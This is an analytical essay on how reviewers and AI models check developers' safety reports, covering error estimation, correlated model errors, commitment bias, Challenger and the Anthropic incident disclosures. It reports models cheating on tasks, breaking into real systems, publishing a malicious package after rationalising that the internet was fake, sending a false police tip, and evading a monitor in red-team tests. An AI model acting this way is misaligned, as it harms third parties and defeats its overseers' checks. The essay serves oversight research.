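Faulty inferences are harder to fix because correcting one can remove support for a conclusion. In the February sabotage report, Anthropic argued, mainly from the incentives in reinforcement learning, that its models were relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR objected that a model could also acquire such goals in earlier stages of training. If so, even perfect evidence about reinforcement learning would not fully answer the question. METR dropped this objection in March and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the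 claim.

A weaker inference stayed in the published pilot. Users could easily trick Opus 4 into ignoring its rules, and Anthropic had treated this as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that being easy to trick had little to do with the ability to carry out such plans, since a gullible person can still be a competent engineer and METR saw no evidence that models were different. It rated the issue minor because Anthropic had better evidence about the model's limits.

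None of the reviews in the table reversed a main conclusion. Anthropic itself made the largest change to a headline rating, between reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. METR questioned the evidence behind the lower rating in the intervening months, but newer and stronger models would have justified the increase on their own.

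### Sound conclusions or dependent readers

The simplest explanation for the unchanged verdicts is that Anthropic was right. The models in the earlier reports had clear limits, and their wide use had not led to a catastrophe. METR also had evidence of its own. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. It reported the cheating publicly and still agreed that the risk was very low.

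METR's two reviews of the February risk report also show that it was willing to embarrass Anthropic. This is good evidence that METR reported its opinions honestly, but it could still be wrong about any evidence it had not seen.

The other explanation is that the readers agreed because they depended on what the developer showed them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics have questioned METR's ability to act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. METR's overall ratings have also mostly matched Anthropic's. It agreed with "very low" for Opus 4.6 and with "low" in August. We would expect this if both were judging the evidence well, but also if METR was anchoring on Anthropic's rating.

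A discovery in August 2026 makes dependence a more serious worry. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company missed the incident when it searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Staff found the transcripts only while assembling material to share with METR.

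When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in February and March, neither it nor Anthropic knew about an incident involving that model a few weeks earlier. Knowing about it might not have changed METR's verdict, because METR had cited the lack of major incidents in public use, not in testing, and a model that believes it is in a simulation may not be trying to harm anyone. But the incident was relevant to a report about harmful actions that a model takes on its own, and no reader could have taken it into account.

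This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because a developer can't show a reviewer what it hasn't found. In October 2025, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, so that claims to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing. Ten months later, preparations to share transcripts revealed an incident that the company had missed.

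The wider search that Anthropic then ran gives the first explanation some support. It covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. If the earlier reviews had relied on a badly unrepresentative picture of the models' behaviour, a search that wide should probably have found more, unless Claude overlooked cases that a person would have caught.

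METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in five reports or sections of reports. These agreements are reassuring only if the reviewers would have noticed a wrong conclusion, and nobody has measured how often they would. If all five conclusions were wrong, reviewers who detect a wrong conclusion half the time would have about a 3% chance of missing all five (0.5⁵), while reviewers who detect one only 5% of the time would have about a 77% chance (0.95⁵).

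METR's embedded staff could use their employee-like access to regrade the claims in the misalignment section, which Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed from the internal report alone, against the underlying records. If most of the grades stayed the same, that would suggest that Anthropic's documents had given a fair picture. If several claims fell from "agree" to "uncertain", earlier agreements based mainly on documents would deserve less trust. Ideally, the staff regrading the claims would not know the original grades, though that may be impractical in an organisation of METR's size.

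Anthropic and its reviewers could also keep a list of relevant facts that came to light after each review, such as the January incident, with the reviewer noting whether each would have changed a grade or the overall verdict. If the list grew long and none of the facts would have changed either, that would suggest the conclusions were sound. Even one fact that would have reversed a verdict would show that the review's readers had relied on incomplete evidence.

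A more direct test would use reports with known faults. With a reviewer's consent, a developer could mix real sections with altered ones that omit an important piece of unfavourable evidence or draw a conclusion that the full records contradict. The reviewer would know that some sections had been altered but not which. Few reviewers would have months to spare, but a small team might need only a week or two to review a single section. Someone other than the developer should choose the alterations, because the developer would test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake it had already thought of.

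## Estimating the errors that both readers missed

When a second reader finds few problems in a report, the report may be sound or the reader may be bad at finding problems. Anthropic had this difficulty in 2026 with the simulated computers on which it trains its models. It had AI models try to cheat in new tasks before training on them, but these checks missed several ways of cheating, partly because the checking models were older and weaker than the one in training. A closer audit found that around half of the computer-use tasks either rewarded cheating or made it possible.

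A reader may find few errors in a report because the report is sound or because the reader is weak. Two methods help to tell which. One is to have two people read the report separately and compare the errors they list. The other is to plant known errors in the text and count how many a reader finds.

### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, letting them go and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have borrowed the method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many errors a document contains:

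estimated total = (errors the first reader found × errors the second reader found) ÷ errors both found

Suppose the first reader finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reader has found half of the first reader's errors. If the second reader has also found half of all the errors, the total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the readers have found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

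This figure is rough, because with numbers this small the true total could plausibly be anywhere from the 16 errors already seen to about 25. It also depends on which objections count as the same. If the lists share eight errors, the estimate falls to 15, with one unseen, and if they share four, it rises to 30, with 12 unseen. "The model had only one attempt" and "the test understates what an attacker could do" might be one objection or two, and someone should decide which before calculating anything. They should also remove objections that turn out to be wrong.

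The estimate requires that the readers not see each other's lists of errors. That rules out the two reviews of Anthropic's pilot report. It also rules out the outside review of Google DeepMind's case, because the reviewers had read the company's own list of weaknesses.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose a report contains ten easy errors and ten hard ones, and each reader has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each reader will find about ten errors, and about eight will be the same. The estimated total is then 12.5. Together the readers have found about 12, so they seem to have nearly finished, but about eight errors remain. The underestimate is worse when the readers have the same training, because they tend to find the same errors hard.

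Readers who look for different things make the estimate too high. If a statistician and a security expert each find ten errors and share only one, the estimated total is 100. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) therefore advises against pairing inspectors who look for different defects, and also against pairing inspectors with the same specialism. But two different specialists will probably find more errors between them, so a developer who can afford only two readers should usually choose the specialists and give up the estimate.

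El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors reading documents with 30 defects, under 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. Of the six versions of the method they tried, they preferred one by the statistician Chapman, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. This version gives 19.4 in the example above and still works when the lists have nothing in common. With skilled inspectors and only easy defects, the median estimate was exactly right. When 20 of the 30 defects were hard, equally skilled inspectors found only 41% of the defects on average, and the median estimate was about 14. In those runs, when the aim was to find at least 57% of the defects, the estimate led to the right decision about whether to inspect again only 2% of the time.

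Data from real inspections are less encouraging still. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, an earlier study to which El-Emam and Laitenberger both contributed, found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. They attribute the difference from their simulation results to the simulation covering more conditions. But the real data deserve more weight, because real inspectors may share misconceptions and the simulated ones did not. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and proposed correcting them with a factor based on experience. Safety reports have too short a history to provide such a factor. Even in software, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in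 software inspections after 10 years research*, concluded that the field needed more experience using the method in practice.

The estimate is therefore a good reason to review a safety report again if it suggests that a dozen errors remain, but a poor reason to stop even if it suggests that only one does.

### What shared blind spots cost

If two readers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%. Out of 100 errors, the first reader misses 30. The second reader catches 21 of those if the misses are independent, but only 10 or 11 if they are correlated.

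A much weaker second reader could do as well if their misses were independent of the first reader's. If the first reader misses 30% of errors and the second catches only 35%, both would also miss 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5% of errors.

Correlation between the readers also makes capture-recapture underestimate the errors that both missed. Suppose there are 100 errors, each reader finds 70, and the correlation is 0.5. About 60 errors are then found by both readers, and 80 or 81 by at least one. Capture-recapture estimates a total of about 82, which implies that about two errors remain, when the true number is 19 or 20.

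Adding more readers of the same kind may not help much either. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe an experiment in which two inspectors did significantly better than one, but four did little better than two. If each inspector had independently missed 30% of defects, going from two to four would have cut the share missed by every inspector from 9% to under 1%. Shared blind spots could explain the small gain, but so could defects that were too hard for anyone to find.

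### Planting known errors

Planting errors in a report measures a reader's ability more directly. Suppose someone adds ten errors, and the reader finds six of them along with 12 genuine ones. If the reader catches genuine errors at the same 60% rate, the report contained about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 genuine errors, and the reader missed about eight. This method needs only one reader, but ten planted errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would mean the report contained between 14 and 46 genuine errors.

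Detection rates can be low. In a trial published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found 2.58 on average, or 29%, and training made little difference. If two readers each caught errors independently at that rate, about half of the errors would escape both. Some reviewers may have stopped listing problems once they had enough to reject the paper, so the figure could understate what they noticed. Software inspectors seem to do better. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average, though that figure doesn't come from planted errors.

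AI developers already use a version of this test on the models that monitor other models. Anthropic gives a model an ordinary job on a Linux computer and tells it to carry out a harmful task at the same time without raising suspicion. Claude Opus 4.8 then reads the transcript and looks for the harmful task. In the condition where Claude Mythos 5.1 was stealthiest, it completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts and did so unnoticed in about 22% of all attempts, so the monitor missed roughly four in ten of the completed tasks. This is close to a worst case, because Anthropic had searched for the prompts that best evaded the monitor. Even so, Anthropic learns more about its monitor from this test than from a month without alarms.

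Planting errors to test a reader is harder in a safety report than in a transcript. It is easy to change a 10% to a 1%, but the most serious mistakes in a report are more likely to be missing evidence or an unquestioned assumption. A reader who catches wrong figures may still miss bad inferences, so each kind of error needs its own detection rate. To plant an omission, someone has to delete a finding from the report while leaving it in records the reader can check. A reader who has only the report would fail that test, however skilled they were. Even if an outsider chooses the errors, they can plant only the kinds that someone has already thought of.

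There is a practical danger too. The altered copy must never reach the people who decide on release.

### AI models as second readers

An AI model can read a long report in minutes, and a fresh copy of the model has no memory of earlier versions of the report. A developer could therefore test it on hundreds of altered reports and measure its detection rate far more precisely than a person's. But the detection rate matters less than whether the model makes the same mistakes as the other readers, especially when those readers are also models or used models to gather the evidence.

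Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Choosing a reader from another company would help only modestly, because with accuracy and other features held fixed, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so this overlap may grow as models improve.

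These percentages count only the questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't the correlation in the 19.5% example. Some wrong answers are also tempting to everyone, including people. Still, the percentages show that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared even their confident errors, although its sample of 46 questions was too small to be conclusive.

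A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A developer that has several models read a safety report should therefore check an objection even if only one model raised it, because a vote could discard an important objection. This will give staff more false alarms to deal with.

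Models also tend to prefer their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other models did, even though the researchers had hidden who wrote what. Revealing the names slightly weakened the preference. So blind reading, which helps with human readers, may not help much with models. A model probably writes what it takes to be a good answer and then judges by the same standard.

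*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which models also favoured others that behaved like them. A judge can have the same standards and make the same mistakes as a model from a different developer. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marker gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own and marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

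Anthropic tests for one form of this bias by asking Claude to grade transcripts of bad behaviour, sometimes telling it that Claude wrote them and sometimes that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points out of ten when told that Claude wrote them, the first clear bias of this kind since Claude Opus 4.7. The difference is reassuringly small, but the test changes only the label. In the medical study the bias appeared without labels, so Anthropic's test may miss most of it.

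None of these studies asked a model to find the flaw in a long argument, which is a second reader's main job.

### Claude's reviews of Anthropic's own assessments

Some evidence on that comes from Anthropic, which had models review its safety assessments before the August 2026 risk report. Several of its system cards include a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". The reviewing model receives a near-final draft of the misalignment section and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels. Anthropic asks it whether the draft misrepresents the internal discussions or leaves out important concerns, and publishes its answer.

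Claude Mythos Preview reviewed the assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, a model that had increasingly speculated during training about how graders would score it. According to the draft, this hadn't affected the model's outward behaviour. Mythos Preview pointed out that there had been no test specifically for a model gaming its training. This is a real gap between the evidence and the conclusion, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. Mythos Preview found no false statements.

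Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1. It spot-checked figures against the underlying data and found that they matched. Its reservations were about what Anthropic had chosen to include. The draft reported one incident in which the model read files outside its test environment, but covered two similar observations, which staff had grouped with that incident, only in aggregate elsewhere. The draft also omitted some known gaps from its list of the tests' blind spots. Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two observations, and that the gaps concerned behaviour too rare for any feasible number of tests to measure.

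An outsider with only the draft could not have found those omissions, and a person would need weeks to read that many internal messages. The best reason to use such a reader is that it can check whether a company's public account matches what its staff are telling each other.

It is much less able to check whether the staff are right. If everyone at the company overlooks a danger, the danger won't appear in the internal messages, and the draft will still match them. An outside partner, not Anthropic's own tests, caught the model reading those files. The partner then searched its older results and found that Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, had done the same thing without anyone noticing.

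Mythos 5 also helped produce the evidence it reviewed. In Anthropic's main behavioural test of Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 was one of the two models that probed for bad behaviour and the only judge that scored the results. If it missed some kind of bad behaviour as a judge, it would probably miss it as a reviewer too. Anthropic also trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what it could see. For these reasons, its approval shouldn't count as a second independent opinion.

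Even a reviewer's own past work can influence its new review. Mythos Preview found its earlier review of the Opus 4.7 assessment and wrote a very similar one for Opus 4.8 unless Anthropic told it not to. Anthropic now asks the reviewer to avoid earlier reviews and points out where it might come across them.

A developer could measure how much a model adds to a human reader's review by giving both the same planted errors. Because the developer knows every planted error, it can count the ones both missed, which capture-recapture can only estimate. Suppose there are 20 planted errors and each reader misses six. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about two, and the model would catch four of the person's six. If four of their misses are the same, the correlation between their misses is about 0.5, and the model catches only two of the person's six.

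## Pressure to keep an earlier conclusion

A reader who finds an error still has to get someone to act on it, which is harder once the company has published its conclusion. If the developer in the network example learns before release that repeated attempts make its model far more successful, it can rewrite the claim and perhaps delay the launch. If it gets the same evidence six months later, after the chief executive has repeated the claim in interviews, correcting it would require the people who wrote it to admit that they missed something obvious.

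A developer's own rules can also make it harder to change a conclusion. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to write an "affirmative case" for any model that passed a certain capability threshold, explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Concluding that a model falls just short of such a threshold saves a lot of work. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet its threshold for extra safeguards on automated research, but Webull carried a report that the company was less confident of this than before. Admitting to lower confidence is honest, but a developer can keep the same conclusion through many reports as the support for it weakens, unless someone has set a minimum level of support.

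Lawyers may also prefer the earlier conclusion. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded a security company, says in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of hacking by AI agents files a criminal complaint. A company that has called such a hack an accident has an obvious reason not to call its model reckless later.

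Some resistance to changing a conclusion is healthy, because the people who reached it may have had better evidence than the person objecting. But an outsider will struggle to tell whether a company is defending a conclusion because it is sound or because changing it would be expensive, since the company behaves in much the same way in either case.

### Escalating commitment

In psychology, escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because you chose it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million in research money, and the other half read that an earlier executive had made that choice. All of them then read how the divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two.

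Students who had picked a division and then saw it do badly gave it about $13 million of the new money on average. The other three groups, including students who had inherited the same bad choice, gave the division funded earlier less than $10 million. The students who made the bad choice and those who inherited it read the same results, so the results can't explain the difference between them. Staw thought the students who had made the choice were trying to justify it.

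*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, found that both responsibility for the first decision and money already spent increase escalation of commitment. Much of that research uses imaginary budgets, and none of it required participants to decide whether a published safety claim was still true. Still, the comparison in Staw's experiment is close to the one that matters here. If Staw is right, someone who wrote a safety report will need stronger evidence to abandon its conclusion than a colleague reading the same file for the first time.

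### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for a freezing night, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to keep hot gas in. They wanted to wait until the O-rings would be at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F, and they had found worrying signs of leakage after it.

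According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, NASA managers on the conference call attacked the recommendation, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

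The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly testified that the engineers were expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Normally a contractor had to show that it was safe. This unannounced change in the burden of proof decided the argument, because the engineers had worrying evidence but could not prove that the launch was unsafe.

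The engineers also presented their evidence badly. Their charts showed only the flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in warm weather as well as cold. The commission added the flights without damage. Of 20 launches at 66°F or above, three had damage, and all four colder launches did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four colder launches would be among the seven with damage is about one in 300, though choosing the dividing line after seeing the data makes that figure look somewhat stronger than it is. The engineers had this information, and a counter-case built on it would have been harder to override, though it might still have lost.

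In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage, because each flight with damage returned safely and they took that as a reason to accept damage on the next. She doubted that anyone had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. On her account, the conclusion that people defended that night was several years old. I find it easier to combine the two explanations than to choose between them.

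 Years of safe returns made the engineers' warning look like an overreaction, and an impatient customer made it expensive to insist.

### Twelve launches and a cancelled release

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*, which thezvi quotes at length. In three and a half years at the company, he oversaw the reports for 12 major launches. He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, so he knew both the rules and how staff applied them. According to Mint, he wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" it fails to take the care he thinks is needed.

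Robinson blames the culture more than any particular rule. He says the company starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up, and that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague there with experience making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. He wants AI companies to work more like airports and power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster.

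OpenAI replied that it was working more with external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". But Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". He thought safety practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough. People who resign in protest are the ones most unhappy with a company, so agreement from Achiam, who hadn't resigned, is useful evidence.

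Robinson's account is good evidence that the people writing OpenAI's safety reports had too little time and too narrow a range of expertise. It is weaker evidence about what happened to the reports' conclusions. The passages that thezvi and Mint quote are about care and culture, and don't describe a reviewer who found a model unsafe and was overruled to meet a launch date. Hurried reviewers may miss a problem entirely, leaving no finding to overrule.

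In September 2026, however, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in alignment tests. So a bad result can stop a launch at OpenAI, which is evidence against the claim that its safety tests are only for show.

One cancellation doesn't tell us how often OpenAI cancels a release after test results this bad. For that, we would also need to know how many such results there have been. OpenAI also made this decision before release, when it had no published claim about the model's safety to take back. It could have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for good reasons and still be slow to admit that a model already in use is less safe than it had said. Robinson may therefore be right about the pace of launches even though OpenAI stopped this one.

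### Anthropic's letter to Congress

Anthropic offers a clearer example of a company defending and then dropping a published conclusion. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test).

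The same report contained evidence that fitted this judgement poorly. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it tried to get money for a phone number to register one, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require a number. Fifteen real systems ran the package. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Anthropic wrote that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, but kept its overall judgement.

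On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 colleagues sent Anthropic 17 questions (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). In the sixteenth, they pointed out that Anthropic seemed to be relying on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what is driving a model. Casar and his colleagues asked whether the company had checked the models' stated belief in any other way.

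Anthropic replied on 24 August. The disputed sentence, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", comes from a letter to Congress. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin later criticised the letter in a list that thezvi reproduces. The list doesn't date the letter, but the 24 August reply is the most likely candidate, since Casar had asked about exactly this classification. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had left most of his questions at least partly unanswered and had said little about the results of the follow-up experiments it mentioned.

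The correction came in stages. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly called the statement to Congress a mistake that did not reflect the company's best understanding. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation in detail, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

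Anthropic published two more assessments in October, both about other events. One covers incidents on outside websites, including one in which a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than some earlier ones. The other assessment covers a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

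| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's statement | Incidents covered | Explanation or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | First report | Break-ins by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Closer to an operational failure |
| Probably 24 August | Letter to Congress | The same three | Misconfiguration, not misaligned goals |
| 31 August | Post on alignment and security | The same three and the British test | Operational failure and two alignment problems |
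| 9 September | Alignment assessment | The same three in depth, and a fourth from January more briefly | Biased reasoning and recklessness |
| 9 October | Report on unintended actions | Separate actions on outside websites | Minimal real-world impact |
| October | Assessment of the British test | Mythos 5's attack on a software project | "A severe form of dishonesty" |

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

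Much of the September assessment is new evidence. Researchers edited what Mythos 5 could see at points in the original transcript and restarted it from there. Clearer signs that the internet was real changed its behaviour little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs that the model had seen during the attack, without the preceding history. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The original model had the same evidence, but it also had a task to finish and a theory that justified continuing.

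Reruns also weakened a reassuring finding from July. Anthropic had been somewhat optimistic because the internal research model, its most recent model, stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. When the researchers reran that part of the transcript, the model kept attacking in most runs.

Anthropic also had reason to doubt the misconfiguration explanation apart from these experiments. On 4 August, almost three weeks before the reply to Casar, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed its own incident, in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. A misconfiguration can't explain why a model attacks real targets when the testers meant it to have internet access. The two tests differed in other ways, so the UK incident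 didn't prove the July explanation wrong, but it was a good reason not to repeat that explanation confidently to Congress.

The sentence in the letter is defensible on a narrow reading. Even in September, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, so "misaligned goals" was arguably the wrong description. But a member of Congress would probably have taken the sentence to mean that nothing was wrong with the models. The configuration mistake did matter, and Anthropic still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened without it. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the failure common to the summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring.

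Anchoring could explain the July report. Anthropic's staff knew from the start that the prompts had told the models they had no internet access, so the first explanation that came to mind was that the models had made an honest mistake. They published a week after starting to look through the transcripts, and Anthropic partly blames that haste. Anchoring explains the August letter less well, because by then the company was running experiments to test whether the models really believed what they had stated.

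Pressure is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's letter to Congress. CFO Dive notes that Anthropic had announced in June that it had confidentially filed to go public, and that some members of Congress were backing a bill to let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That made "misconfiguration" a much safer word than "misalignment". This is a motive, but it doesn't prove that pressure shaped the wording. Someone in the policy team may have copied the July wording without asking the researchers whether they still believed it. Either way, if Perez is right, people at Anthropic had a better answer than the one the company gave, which makes this mainly an organisational failure. The drafts of the letter and a list of who approved them would show whether the company chose the wording under pressure or copied it without checking.

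Thezvi reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. The company does deserve credit for the September assessment, in which it reversed a published conclusion within six weeks and described its own mistake. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, but Anthropic said METR could have as long as it needed.

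### Making a conclusion easier to reopen

Deciding in advance what would change the conclusion is the defence with the best experimental support. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people put less money into a failing product when they had minimum targets that would trigger a change of course if missed. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin found that managers were more willing to drop a failing product if they had committed beforehand to a stopping rule.

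In July, Anthropic could have written, for example, that it would withdraw the operational explanation if Mythos 5 kept attacking after researchers edited the transcript to make the internet look more real. Anyone drafting a letter in August would then have known that the explanation was provisional and which experiment would settle it.

A condition is of little use if the people it binds can set it aside. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of O-ring damage, but the manager responsible for the boosters regularly waived it, including for Challenger's last flight. Changing a rule can have the same effect as waiving it. Discussing Anthropic's August risk report, thezvi argues that the bar for changing safety rules in response to a pending event should be much higher, even if keeping a rule that now looks foolish has some real drawbacks. A fair compromise would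 let companies change a rule at any time but keep the old version in force for any model already under assessment.

Routine checks also need rules for when to reopen an earlier conclusion. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to the simulated tasks it uses to train its models and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Each flagged task had to be fixed and given a new certificate before it could enter another training run, which put the burden of proof on the person who wanted to keep using it. Yet Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

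A second defence is to give each reassessment to a new author. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. Their replacements had not approved those loans, but they also had a reason to be harsh, because a new manager who declares losses early can easily blame them on the previous manager. Boulding and colleagues avoided that problem by running an experiment, and also found that bringing in a new decision-maker helped.

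The new author should see the evidence before the old explanation. When Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught the four...
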